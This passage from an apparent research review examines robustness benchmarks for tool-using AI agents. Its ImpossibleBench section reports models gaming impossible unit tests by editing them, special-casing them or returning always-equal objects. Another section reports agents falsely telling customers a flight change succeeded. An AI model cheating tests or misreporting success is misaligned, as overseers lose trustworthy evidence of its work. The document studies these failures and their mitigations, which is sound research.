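Zhou and colleagues say the differences between error types are small compared with those between models, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. One explanation is that their scoring rule rewards an immediate retry after every kind of error. Retrying is sensible after a timeout on a harmless lookup. But if the service says that the user's credentials have expired, retrying with the same credentials will normally fail, and a good agent would tell the user. If the service reports too many requests, the agent should wait. Much of the two largest drops may therefore reflect sensible behaviour. The average drop for the other four errors is 21 points.

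Some failures were clearly the agent's fault. In one task, a user supplied a security token and asked for their bank balance. After a timeout, the small model ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B asked for the token again instead of repeating the call. Across all six errors, 47% of this model's failures contained no second tool call. The rest contained a wrong call, often to the same tool with slightly different arguments. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the timeout up to three times, the model's success rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

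Larger models did not consistently cope better with misleading labels or tool errors.

| Model family | "Reward" drop: 8B | 14B | 32B | Transition drop: 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 40.9 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 37.7 |
| MUA-RL | 40.1 | 33.4 | 39.7 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 21.8 |
| LoopTool | 42.9 | – | 50.9 | 29.6 | – | 39.6 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Even so, a fourfold increase in model size brought no reliable improvement. Zhou and colleagues write that the largest MUA-RL model had the smallest drops in its family, but the 14-billion-parameter version did better in both of these categories. We also can't tell from these results what happens in models far larger than 32 billion parameters.

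How a model learned to use tools seems to matter more. ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B learned through rewards, and its success rate fell from 64% to 32% when the first tool call returned an error. The rate fell from 60% to 2% for a version of the same base model that learned by imitating examples. Both had trained on clean tasks, so practice with tool errors can't explain the difference.

### Tests that demand the wrong answer

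A programming agent can often see the unit tests used to judge its work, which check whether code gives the expected results. It can run them and keep editing until they all pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests so that they contradict the written task.

One task is to write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with *k* = 3, the correct answer is 2, because only 12 and 18 qualify. In the "one-off" version, the tester changes a single expected answer, here from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tester keeps the correct test and adds another that contradicts it, so no ordinary function can pass both.

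Zhong and colleagues tell the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it finds a flawed test. An agent that obeys can't pass, so the ideal pass rate, which they call the "cheating rate", is 0%. This departs from the usual rule that a perturbed task must remain solvable, because the experiment measures what an agent does when it can't succeed honestly.

The researchers used a language model to alter tasks from LiveCodeBench, which contains short algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, which contains real bugs in larger software projects. For SWE-bench, they checked that the altered tests rejected both the official bug fix and the unrepaired code, and so discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

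GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. These models date from 2025, so current models may have different rates.

Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it. More elaborate solutions counted how often a function had run, so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or returned an object made to compare as equal to any number. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks.

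A pass on the digit-counting task is cheating because the specification determines the answer. Bug reports are often less precise, so a pass there may not always be cheating. The validity check shows that the official fix fails the altered test, but not that every fix based on a reasonable reading of the report would fail. An agent might treat a one-off test as a clarification of a vague report. That could be one reason why GPT-5 passed more of the one-off tasks than the conflicting ones, where two tests contradict each other and the altered one is harder to interpret as a clarification.

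A low cheating rate is also ambiguous, because an agent that tries to edit a test and fails gets the same score as one that reports the contradiction. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, perhaps partly because their attempts succeeded more often. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

### A way to stop

Small changes to the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. When it also told them to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to tailor their code to the tests, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks,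 the stricter prompt helped much less, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

In the main experiments, however, agents had no real way to stop, because they had to complete a fixed number of turns. After each unsuccessful submission, they received feedback about the tests they had failed. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by requesting human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. For the two OpenAI models, much of the original cheating rate therefore depended on the harness as well as the model.

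Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks because they lost useful information. Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them and preserved normal performance. This worked well for Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but an agent could still write code that recognized a test. Language models that looked for cheating caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the tasks are more realistic.

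ImpossibleBench tests finished models, so it can't show where they learned to cheat. Flawed tests in the training data are one possible source. If a developer trains a model on a task whose test expects the wrong answer, the test rejects every honest solution and rewards any code that detects the test and returns the expected value. Under GRPO, a single successful trick in a group of honest attempts would get the highest score. Correcting for random noise would not help, because the test is wrong in the same way every time. The developer would have to repair the test, remove the task or reward the model for reporting that the task and test conflict.

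## Whether injected faults test what they claim and resemble real failures

When an agent repeats a false tool result to a customer, testers can conclude that it ignored signs of a problem only if it had seen such signs. To check this in τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, He et al. recorded what each agent had read before it first relied on the false information.

### The flight that didn't change

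A silent fault can make `update_reservation_flights` report success while leaving the reservation unchanged. One agent may immediately tell the customer that the flight was changed, while another may reread the reservation, see the old flight, and still tell the customer it was changed.

To separate these cases, He and colleagues define fault adoption as treating the false information as true in at least one message or action. An agent that uses the value only to check it has not adopted the fault. The first use is the first message or action after the fault that depends on the affected fact, whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong. Counterevidence is information the agent has read that contradicts the fault. To be valid, it must meet five conditions:

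- Its source is at least as authoritative as the faulty result.
- It concerns the same reservation, order or other record.
- It concerns the same state or request. (A reservation that the agent read before trying to change the flight can't show whether the change worked.)
- The injected fault has not altered it.
- Together with what the agent knows about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict the fault.

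The last condition excludes information that is merely relevant. In one shop fault, a tool reports the wrong option for an item in an order. A product page that lists every option doesn't contradict the report until the agent knows which option the customer ordered.

Counterevidence can arrive before the first use, after it or never. The researchers include a fault only if they have recorded a sequence of ordinary tool calls that would show the agent valid counterevidence in time. The sequence need not complete the task, so this check guarantees that an agent can detect the fault but not that it can change the flight.

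The study used 30 cases for each of four faults, and each agent faced faults only in tasks it had solved without them. The five agents used the same harness with different models: two from DeepSeek, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Claude Sonnet 5. Together they completed 1,191 runs with injected faults.

### Why an adoption rate doesn't measure disregard of evidence

The main analysis of the false success message covers 141 runs, one for each pair of agent and case. Agents adopted the fault in 101 of them.

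| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After first use | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |
| All runs | 141 | 101 (72%) |

The 72% overstates how often agents disregard contradicting evidence. In 57 of the 101 runs where the agent adopted the false report, it never saw any such evidence, and in 27 it saw the evidence only after relying on the report. The agent claimed success despite having read the unchanged reservation in only 17 runs.

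The difference matters when improving an agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs, but it never reread the reservation, so the test doesn't show how it would handle the evidence. DeepSeek's Flash model reread the reservation in time in 25 of 30 runs, and the published counts imply that it still adopted the fault in at least 13 of those. V4-Pro would need to start checking the reservation, while Flash would need to act on what it had read. GPT-5.6-Luna reread the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault in only one.

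An agent that never checks isn't necessarily careless, because the tool's documentation says a success message means the change went through. The 30% and 100% figures also don't measure how much the evidence itself helped, because the agents chose whether to look for it, and those that looked may have been more careful in general.

An experiment by He et al. shows how much the interface matters. They removed a cue that had led agents to reread the reservation, then compared 115 matched runs by four of the models.

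| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reread the reservation | 61 | 18 |
| Agent saw the evidence before first use | 54 | 0 |
| Agent adopted the fault | 76 | 115 |

Adoption rose from 66% to 100% even though the models, tasks and fault were the same. Two research groups could therefore inject the same fault and report very different rates because one group's interface encouraged checking. Results also varied by chance when the interface was fixed. Of the 89 combinations of model and case with repeated runs, 11 changed category between runs, for example from seeing the evidence in time to seeing it late.

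### When the contradiction is in the same record

Two of the four faults avoid this problem because the altered record itself contains evidence of the error. One moves the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight. For the Dallas reservation, which leaves on 22 May, the record might show a return on 20 May. The agent can see that this is impossible without another tool call, yet agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. The other fault changes the type of a payment method in a record but leaves its identifier intact, and agents adopted the false type in 89 of 150 runs.

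These results support the claim that agents often act on a false value even when they have already read enough to reject it. The false success message can't support that claim on its own. The results don't show whether the agents noticed the contradiction and dismissed it or never noticed it.

An agent can also claim success during a run and drop the claim by the end. Of the 27 runs in which the agent saw the unchanged reservation too late, 26 ended with it no longer claiming success. Of the 17 in which it had seen the reservation in time and claimed success anyway, 14 ended with it still claiming success. A test that scores only the last message would credit most of the late group with a recovery. That is fair to the final message, but the customer may already have acted on the earlier claim, for example by booking a hotel for the extra night.

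### Automated judges often miss the first error

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so testers want a program to find the point where an agent first relied on a false value. People can find this point reliably. Three reviewers independently labelled 120 faulted runs, and when all three located a first error, they chose the same step in 84 of 86 cases.

A language-model judge that read the transcript, tool list and policy identified the exact step of the first error in only 34% of the 88 runs where that step was known. When given a description of the fault and of what would refute it, the judge identified the step in 49% of runs. AgentRx, a program for diagnosing agent failures, did so in 51% with similar information. Both were better at deciding whether the agent had adopted the fault, with an F1 score of 0.82. Like Ask-F1, this score is calculated from precision and recall.

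Even that score hides two problems. First, the judges tended to mistake encountering a fault for believing it. Given the description, the language model wrongly reported adoption in 16 of the 20 runs it assessed where the agent encountered a fault but did not adopt it. Second, AgentRx caught 93% of adoptions when the agent saw counterevidence in time, but only 9% when none ever appeared. A benchmark that relied on AgentRx would therefore greatly overrate agents that never check their work.

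### When the model already knows the answer

An agent may have reason to doubt a tool even when no other record contradicts it, because the model can sometimes answer the question without it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with false search results, false document summaries from a second model and wrong outputs from a program that runs code. They measured how often agents passed on the false content. Their override rate is the same measure, restricted to questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

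| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summary from another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. On a subset of the search questions, even the large models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer about half the time.

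Giving up a correct answer is sometimes reasonable, though. If someone asks who the German chancellor is, a sensible agent should normally prefer a fresh search result to its memory. The false answer in that test was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. He et al. would not count a model's memory as valid counterevidence, because the agent didn't read it in an authoritative record during the task.

The arithmetic tests are harder to excuse, since the answer to a multiplication doesn't change over time. They also show that agents treat the same number differently depending on where it comes from. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of the wrong results when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied them. (Agents had access to different tools in the two conditions, so the source may not explain the whole gap.)

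When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of runs and contained the correct value in 64–73%. Yet across all models, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning to the user. Yang and colleagues then told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. Adoption of wrong results fell from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code tool and from 75.4% to 70.0% with search, and accuracy barely fell when the tools were right.

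*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) adds a condition that most fault tests lack, in which the agent runs through the same steps but receives no evidence about the task. Suppose an agent scores 90% with a working search tool and 50% with a corrupted one. The corrupted tool is still useful if the agent scores 40% with no evidence, but the agent would be better off ignoring it if that score is 60%. The study found agents that benefited from good tools but did worse with persistently misleading ones than with no evidence.

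### Whether the fault reached the agent

A fault attached to a tool has no effect if the agent never calls that tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), timeouts took effect in 99% of trials and corrupted results in 97%. The rates were lower for missing tools (71%) and changed data formats (74%), even though the testers had attached both faults to tools in the reference solution.

Including trials where the fault never took effect understates the harm it causes. If missing tools lowered success by 20 points across all trials, the loss in the 71% where the fault took effect would be about 28 points (20 / 0.71), assuming success in the others didn't change. A comparison with timeouts would then make missing tools look less harmful than they are.

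Restricting the analysis to affected runs creates a different problem, because each agent is then measured on its own subset of tasks. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), data-analysis agents had success rates of 92–99%, which fell by 26–39 percentage points when some of their tools returned corrupted data. Agents differed in whether they called those tools, so the study uses the rates among affected runs to describe behaviour, not to rank agents.

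Testers can catch some of these mistakes before they collect any data. The self-test in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* confirms on every task that clean runs contain no fault, that each fault fires exactly once and that the same inputs reproduce the same fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) covers a subtler case, in which the injector redirects a call to the wrong tool. The wrong tool must behave differently from the right one. Otherwise, the agent receives a good answer and the test records a fault that had no consequences.

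### Whether the altered task still means the same thing

When a language model rewrites a task, someone has to check that the original answer is still correct. Zhou and colleagues sampled about 50 texts from each of four kinds of edit and had GPT-5.4 rate from 1 to 5 how well each preserved the original meaning. The averages ranged from 4.7 to 5.0, and no text scored below 3.

This audit found no bad edits among 50, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. A score of 3 also means that a detail has become ambiguous, which can be enough to fail an exact check. In one edit that the judge scored 3, the tool needed the standard deviation of a distribution, but the rewritten description asked for a "variance measure". An agent that supplied the variance (the square of the standard deviation) would follow the new description and still get the task wrong.

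Simple automated checks can confirm that a model made the requested number of edits, but they don't detect lost meaning. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *WorkflowPerturb*, had language models damage workflows, which are step-by-step plans with a record of which steps depend on others. Depending on the type of edit, 18–45% of GPT-4o's first attempts failed the automated checks, mainly because it altered too many or too few steps. After repairs, the researchers read 90 of the results and found 89 acceptable. In the other, GPT-4o was supposed to merge steps without losing any, but it kept the instruction to print a shipping label and dropped the one to send the parcel.

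The test environment can also introduce unintended faults. *SynthTools* (2025) uses a language model to simulate tools, and its validation program judged 94% of the simulated responses correct. The other 6% are unrecorded faults that can also appear in runs without injected faults, which lowers the baseline and makes the effect of the injected faults harder to measure.

### Whether the score tracks the damage

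A stress test with several levels of severity is useful only if its score falls as the damage grows. Kanda and colleagues checked this for seven automatic measures of workflow quality. They made 44,757 damaged versions of 4,973 reference workflows by removing, merging or rewording 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps in each.

No measure worked for every kind of damage. The two that compare a workflow's structure with the reference fell almost linearly as more steps were removed. A language-model judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.28 between 10% and 30% missing steps but by only 0.04 between 30% and 50%, so it barely distinguished serious damage from worse damage. BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, rose from 0.68 to 0.72 over the same interval, even though the damage was getting worse. It compares steps in order and stops at the end of the shorter workflow, so as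 more steps were deleted, it covered only the earliest ones, which had usually moved the least.

The researchers also recommend score thresholds at which a company should review a new workflow. The threshold for missing steps failed to flag 41.6% of workflows that had lost 30% of their steps. Harmless paraphrases triggered false alarms up to 21.5% of the time.

The severity labels are only approximate. Half of the workflows have six steps or fewer, and the number of edits is always rounded up, so "10%" of a six-step workflow means one step, or 17%. More importantly, the labels are based on the number of steps affected, regardless of what those steps do. Losing the step that sends the parcel is worse than losing a reminder to check the address, but both count as one missing step. Kanda and colleagues never execute the workflows, so their results can't show which damage would cause a failure.

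### Whether agents recognize a fault as artificial

If an agent can tell that a fault is part of a test, its response may not predict what it would do for a real customer. There is little direct evidence on this. In early versions of the simulator for *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents worked out that they were in a simulation, but they did so from features of the environment, namely timestamps that started at zero and placeholder names, rather than from a fault. The Qwen models doubted a tool's answer, which is different from suspecting a test. Xu and colleagues found no suspicion of tampering in the failed runs they read.

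Artificial error messages could still reveal that an agent is being tested. Zhou and colleagues use the same six messages every time, which makes the experiment easy to repeat but gives developers fixed phrases to train on. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) takes some of its faults from real software. For a "permission denied" error, the testers make a file unreadable before the run, so the operating system itself refuses access. Some network and login errors come from an actual web server. The remaining faults, such as a locked database, imitate what the real component would return.

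### What goes wrong in deployed agents

A fault that looks realistic may still be rare in practice. Several groups have studied failures in deployed agents, mostly through bug reports and accounts of incidents.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on 547 safety failures, confirmed by hand, from 16,586 GitHub issues about widely used coding tools. Severe incidents often involved unauthorized changes, misleading claims that work was complete, or failures to stop safely. These findings are a good reason to test whether agents falsely claim success, but they don't show that tools often return false success messages, because agents also made unsupported claims when they couldn't finish a task.

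*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) classifies silent failures in a single production system and publishes reports on 22 incidents. These reports confirm that silent failures happen outside benchmarks, though one system can't show how common they are elsewhere. *When Agents Fail* (2026) covers a broader population by collecting 2,929 developer posts about agents and keeping the 951 relevant ones. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies faults in software built on MCP, a standard way to connect agents to tools.

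Some problems in deployment come from the platform that hosts an agent rather than from the user or a tool. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines what happens when the platform restarts, replaces or shuts down the agent. If the airline's agent restarts just after changing a flight and loses its memory of the conversation, it may try to make the change again, even though every tool has worked correctly. Neither the 22 perturbations of Zhou and colleagues nor the ten kinds of noise in AgentNoiseBench include a restart.

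### From a bug report to a benchmark

Zhou and colleagues tie each of their perturbations to a GitHub issue, a published study or both. They went back to every issue they cited to check that it matched the perturbation, and replaced two that didn't. They acknowledge that four of the 22 perturbation types have only indirect support from GitHub issues.

Several of the other injected faults match the reported bugs less closely, because the bug and the fault put the model in different situations.

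| Injected fault | What the cited report describes | What the agent faces in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | With no time limit set, the agent hangs forever | A message that the call has timed out |
| Duplicate tool names | The software running the agent freezes | A choice between two tools with the same name |
| Failed login | A missing login header causes a silent failure | A message that the credentials are invalid or expired |
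| Unreadable response | A malformed reply causes a tool call to vanish silently | A message that the response is unreadable |
| Server error | The server running the model disconnects during a benchmark run | A message that the tool's server has failed |

In the LangChain report, the agent hangs because no timeout error ever arrives. A model that retries perfectly after the benchmark's error message would still hang in the situation that inspired the test. A time limit in the harness would fix that bug. Timeouts and server errors do happen in real services, so the injected faults are plausible, but these reports don't show that models often have to respond to them.

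A bug report also shows that a fault happened but not how often, because it doesn't record how many times the same operation worked. Ordinary timeouts may be too familiar for anyone to report, while a strange crash that occurred once may attract a long discussion. Popular software collects more reports because more people use it. Silent faults are especially easy to undercount, since someone has to notice a wrong result before reporting it. The 547 safety failures in 16,586 issues likewise don't mean that coding agents fail dangerously 3% of the time, because the issues are mostly complaints and requests and leave out millions of uneventful sessions.

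Interaction logs are a better source because they also record what went right. Wang and colleagues annotated large-scale logs of conversations between users and agents, counted how often problems occurred, and chose the kinds of noise that were both common and harmful. But their description of the method doesn't include the counts. They then tuned the noise to do as much damage as possible, so a kind of noise may be common in the logs but unusually severe in the benchmark.

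### Why frequency changes the ranking

In an invented example, Agent A completes 90% of tasks with a timeout but only 20% of tasks with a false success message. Agent B completes 70% and 60%, respectively. A benchmark that gives the two faults equal weight would rank B first, with an average of 65% against 55%, but the expected number of failures in deployment depends on how often each fault occurs.

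| Faults in 10,000 tasks | Failures by Agent A | Failures by Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 timeouts and 1 false success message | 10.8 | 30.4 |
| 50 timeouts and 50 false success messages | 45 | 35 |

If false success messages are rare, A causes about a third as many failures as B. A company might still prefer B if a false confirmation does much more harm than an unfinished request, so it needs to know how much harm each fault does as well as how often it occurs.

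Companies that run agents could measure how often explicit faults occur fairly easily, by dividing the number of error codes by the number of tool calls. Silent faults are harder to measure. *When Agentic Executions Fail* identifies a corrupted tool output by comparing it with a clean run of the same task, but a live system has no clean run. An airline, for example, would have to take a random sample of the flight changes its tools reported as successful and check each one against the reservation database.

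## Why robustness scores from different groups disagree

The choice of faults can also change which part of the agent loop looks weakest. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that agents handle broken tools well but are sensitive to reworded requests. Zhou and colleagues concluded the opposite with AgentRobustBench, and Wang and colleagues mostly did too with AgentNoiseBench. Developers could therefore reach different conclusions about what to fix first, depending on which study they read.

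### The Princeton measurements

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA. The oldest model dates from March 2024 and the newest from May 2026. They calculated three retention scores for each model, capped each at 1, and averaged them:

- For fault robustness, they make each tool call fail with a nominal probability of 20%. Timeouts account for 30% of the faults, server errors for 25%, rate limits for 20% and network failures for 15%. The remaining 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty replies.
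- For environment robustness, they rename fields and parameters, change date formats and rearrange tool replies. On GAIA they also edit the question, so that one becomes "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you."
- For prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrites each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

The group also runs a public dashboard, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). On HAL, *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents and *Robustness on GAIA* lists 12.

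| What changes | τ-bench: average retention (range) | GAIA: average retention (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.97 (0.81–1.00) | 0.93 (0.77–1.00) |
| Data and tool formats | 0.95 (0.72–1.00) | 0.90 (0.67–1.00) |
| Wording of the request | 0.91 (0.74–1.00) | 0.81 (0.60–0.94) |

Seven of the 13 agents on τ-bench scored exactly 1.00 with tool faults, about as many as we would expect if the faults had no effect. In that case, chance would put about half of the agents at or above their clean score, and the cap would record all of those as 1.00. With reworded requests, only one agent reached 1.00 on τ-bench and none did on GAIA, so the rewording probably hurt performance somewhat.

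On GAIA, rewording hurt mostly the weak agents. The seven with clean scores below 40% kept 75% of their score on average, and the other five kept 90%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench limits the damage from a misreading because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, an agent that misreads the question may start a completely different web search and build every later step on it.

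τ-bench also puts a buffer between the rewording and the agent. The written request normally goes to the user simulator, which composes its own messages. Rabanser and colleagues told the simulator to keep up the casual style, but the agent can still ask it what it meant. A GAIA question comes with nobody to ask.

Some of the GAIA loss may come from rewrites that changed the question. The only filter Rabanser and colleagues describe removes formatting debris and texts shorter than ten characters. One of their examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A casual version names Paris outright, which makes the task easier by removing most of the reasoning. But other rewrites could lose a detail, and GAIA requires a nearly exact match with the stored answer.

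### The three studies side by side

The last two rows of this table convert each study's published averages to retention, so that they are on the same scale.

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base tasks | 26 airline tasks and 165 GAIA tasks | 199 short tasks, most with one correct tool call | A quarter of τ²-bench and VitaBench, plus 500 search questions |
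| Models | 15 commercial models | 20 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and o4-mini | 24 mostly large models |
| Who writes the changed text | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini (typos) and GPT-5-mini (paraphrases) | A model with a prompt tuned to harm a reference agent |
| Changes to the user's text | Casual rewording with typos and fragments | Either typos or a paraphrase | Ambiguity, contradictions, digressions and other noise |
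| Tool faults | Mostly explicit errors | Explicit errors | Explicit errors and four kinds of bad data |
| Severity | 20% of calls, but about 2% after automatic retries | Every task | As harmful as the tuning could make it, with no stated share of calls |
| Timing | Any call | The first call | Not stated for the main scores |
| Does a retry succeed? | Almost always | A correct second call earns full credit | Not stated |
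| Metric | Capped retention | Drop in points | Average success over four runs |
| Retention with changed user text | 0.91 (τ-bench), 0.81 (GAIA) | 0.88 (typos), 0.97 (paraphrases) | 0.89 (τ²-bench), 0.81 (VitaBench) |
| Retention with tool faults | 0.97 (τ-bench), 0.93 (GAIA) | 0.56 | 0.66 (τ²-bench), 0.77 (VitaBench) |

The studies' results on edited user text differ much less than their conclusions suggest. Every study found a loss between 3% and 19%, which is about the range you would expect when some edits are harsher than others. The main disagreement is over broken tools, where the loss ranges from 3% to 44%.

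Their category names are also confusing. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues count lower-case letters in a question as a change of "environment", whereas Zhou and colleagues would group them with typos under "observation". Zhou and colleagues report their largest drop under "reward", but it comes from misleading tool names and descriptions, which Rabanser and colleagues never tested.

### What could explain the clash over tools

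The simplest explanation is that the Princeton agents rarely saw an error. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested solved 66% of clean tasks on average. When the first call failed, that rate fell by 29 points, a loss of 44% of their successes. If errors reached the Princeton agents on 2.1% of calls, as the pseudocode implies, an agent making five to ten calls would meet at least one error in 10–19% of tasks. If it lost 44% of its successes in those tasks and none in the others, its retention would be between 0.92 and 0.96, close to the 0.97 that Princeton HAL reports. The two studies could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about nearly the same weakness because their agents met errors at very different rates.

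This calculation assumes that the software behaves as the pseudocode describes. If the software instead passed every fault on to the model, an agent making ten calls would encounter at least one in 89% of tasks, and retention near 1 would be evidence of skill at recovery. Counting the error messages in the transcripts would show whether the faults reached the model.

Differences in the mix of errors explain little of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues found that invalid credentials did the most damage, and the Princeton study's detailed list of faults contains no credential errors, though its main text mentions authentication faults. But if we leave out the faults that only one study used and weight Zhou and colleagues' measured drops by the Princeton mix, the average drop shrinks only from 29 points to about 25.

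The two studies have no model in common, so differences between models could affect this comparison. Large commercial models may be better at retrying than open models with a few billion parameters, even though size made no reliable difference up to 32 billion parameters.

Model choice does little to explain why Rabanser and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report different robustness scores, because both groups tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. These four models kept between 53% and 75% of their clean scores under the tool noise that Wang and colleagues added to τ²-bench, while every agent on both Princeton dashboards kept at least 77% under tool faults.

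The choice of tasks may account for some of that gap. Wang and colleagues publish separate results for airline and shop tasks, with 15 model configurations scored under every kind of noise in both. The average for these configurations on shop tasks fell from 72% to 60% with user noise and to 47% with tool noise. On airline tasks, it fell from 71% to 60% with user noise and to 59% with tool noise. The airline tasks are the only customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, and neither group found tool noise clearly worse than user noise on them. However, the airline tables are the ones with the apparent copying errors, so the averages for user noise and tool noise may be close only because some of the same numbers appear in both.

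Execution failures such as a 503 error, rather than bad data, caused the largest losses in the shop tasks. With these failures, agents solved 31% of shop tasks, compared with 58% of airline tasks. These figures are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't report how long a failure lasts or how many calls it affects. If the error never clears, many shop tasks may have become impossible.

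Severity, timing and the effect of a retry therefore all vary together between studies, and the published data can't separate them. The data also can't separate the effect of small models from the effect of single-call tasks in AgentRobustBench, because every model there was tested on the same short tasks. An agent that can't recover from one error in a single-call task fails the task, whereas an agent in a long conversation may get several more chances.

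### How much the harness changes the score

None of the three studies compared harnesses, although Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a different one could produce a qualitatively different result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice between comparable leading models does. In one example it cites from public leaderboards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks in one harness and 34% in another.

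Those public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. The minimal harness gives the model its full history and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one compresses the history, offers fewer tools and retries failed calls up to three times. The full one adds checks on the model's work and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong.

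| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Range | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

Zhang and colleagues compared how much scores varied with the harness and with the model. Each model's scores had an average variance of 18.5 squared percentage points across harnesses, 7.8 times the average variance of 2.4 across models within a harness. Each model also ranked first in a different harness.

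Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models and harnesses they compared, and they don't claim it is universal. Their models scored within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, while their harnesses ranged from bare to elaborate. With one weak model, two strong ones and three similar harnesses, the ratio could easily have fallen below one. The changes in ranking are also fragile, since Kimi's lead in the improved harness is one extra success in 200 runs. But even if the exact ratio means little, every model gained at least 8.5 points, which is good evidence that harnesses matter.

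All of these tasks were clean, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness. But the improved harness retries after timeouts, rate limits and brief network failures, so it could hide an injected timeout that the minimal harness would pass on to the model. For a buyer, these retries are an advantage of the agent.

Zhang and colleagues describe a perturbation test they have not yet run. They would put GPT-5.4 in the improved harness and either shuffle the order of the retrieved passages or multiply the numbers in tool results by random factors with a standard deviation of 1%, 5% or 10%. They would run each of 50 programming tasks 50 times under each perturbation and 50 times without one, and count how often the final output differed from the unperturbed result.

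The plan has weaknesses that could be fixed before it is run. A different output can be just as good, because two different patches can both repair a bug. Noise of 1% could also turn line 200 of a file into line 202, an error that may send the agent to the wrong code. And since the plan uses only one model and one harness, it would need at least one more harness to test its main idea, that better harnesses absorb small disturbances.

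### How much of a ranking is chance

If an agent has a true success rate of 70% and a tester gives it 25 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25), or about nine percentage points. Scores from 52% to 88% would be unsurprising. Two agents tested on separate sets of 25 tasks would have to differ by about 25 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from each benchmark, so their robustness rankings were almost bound to shift somewhat by chance.

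Running the clean and perturbed versions of the same tasks helps, because a task that is hard in both versions no longer affects the comparison. The result then depends on how many tasks change from success to failure or back. Suppose that five of 25 tasks fail only with the fault and two fail only without it. The net drop is three tasks, or 12 points, but its standard error is still about ten points. If the fault had no effect, seven changed tasks would split at least this unevenly 45% of the time.

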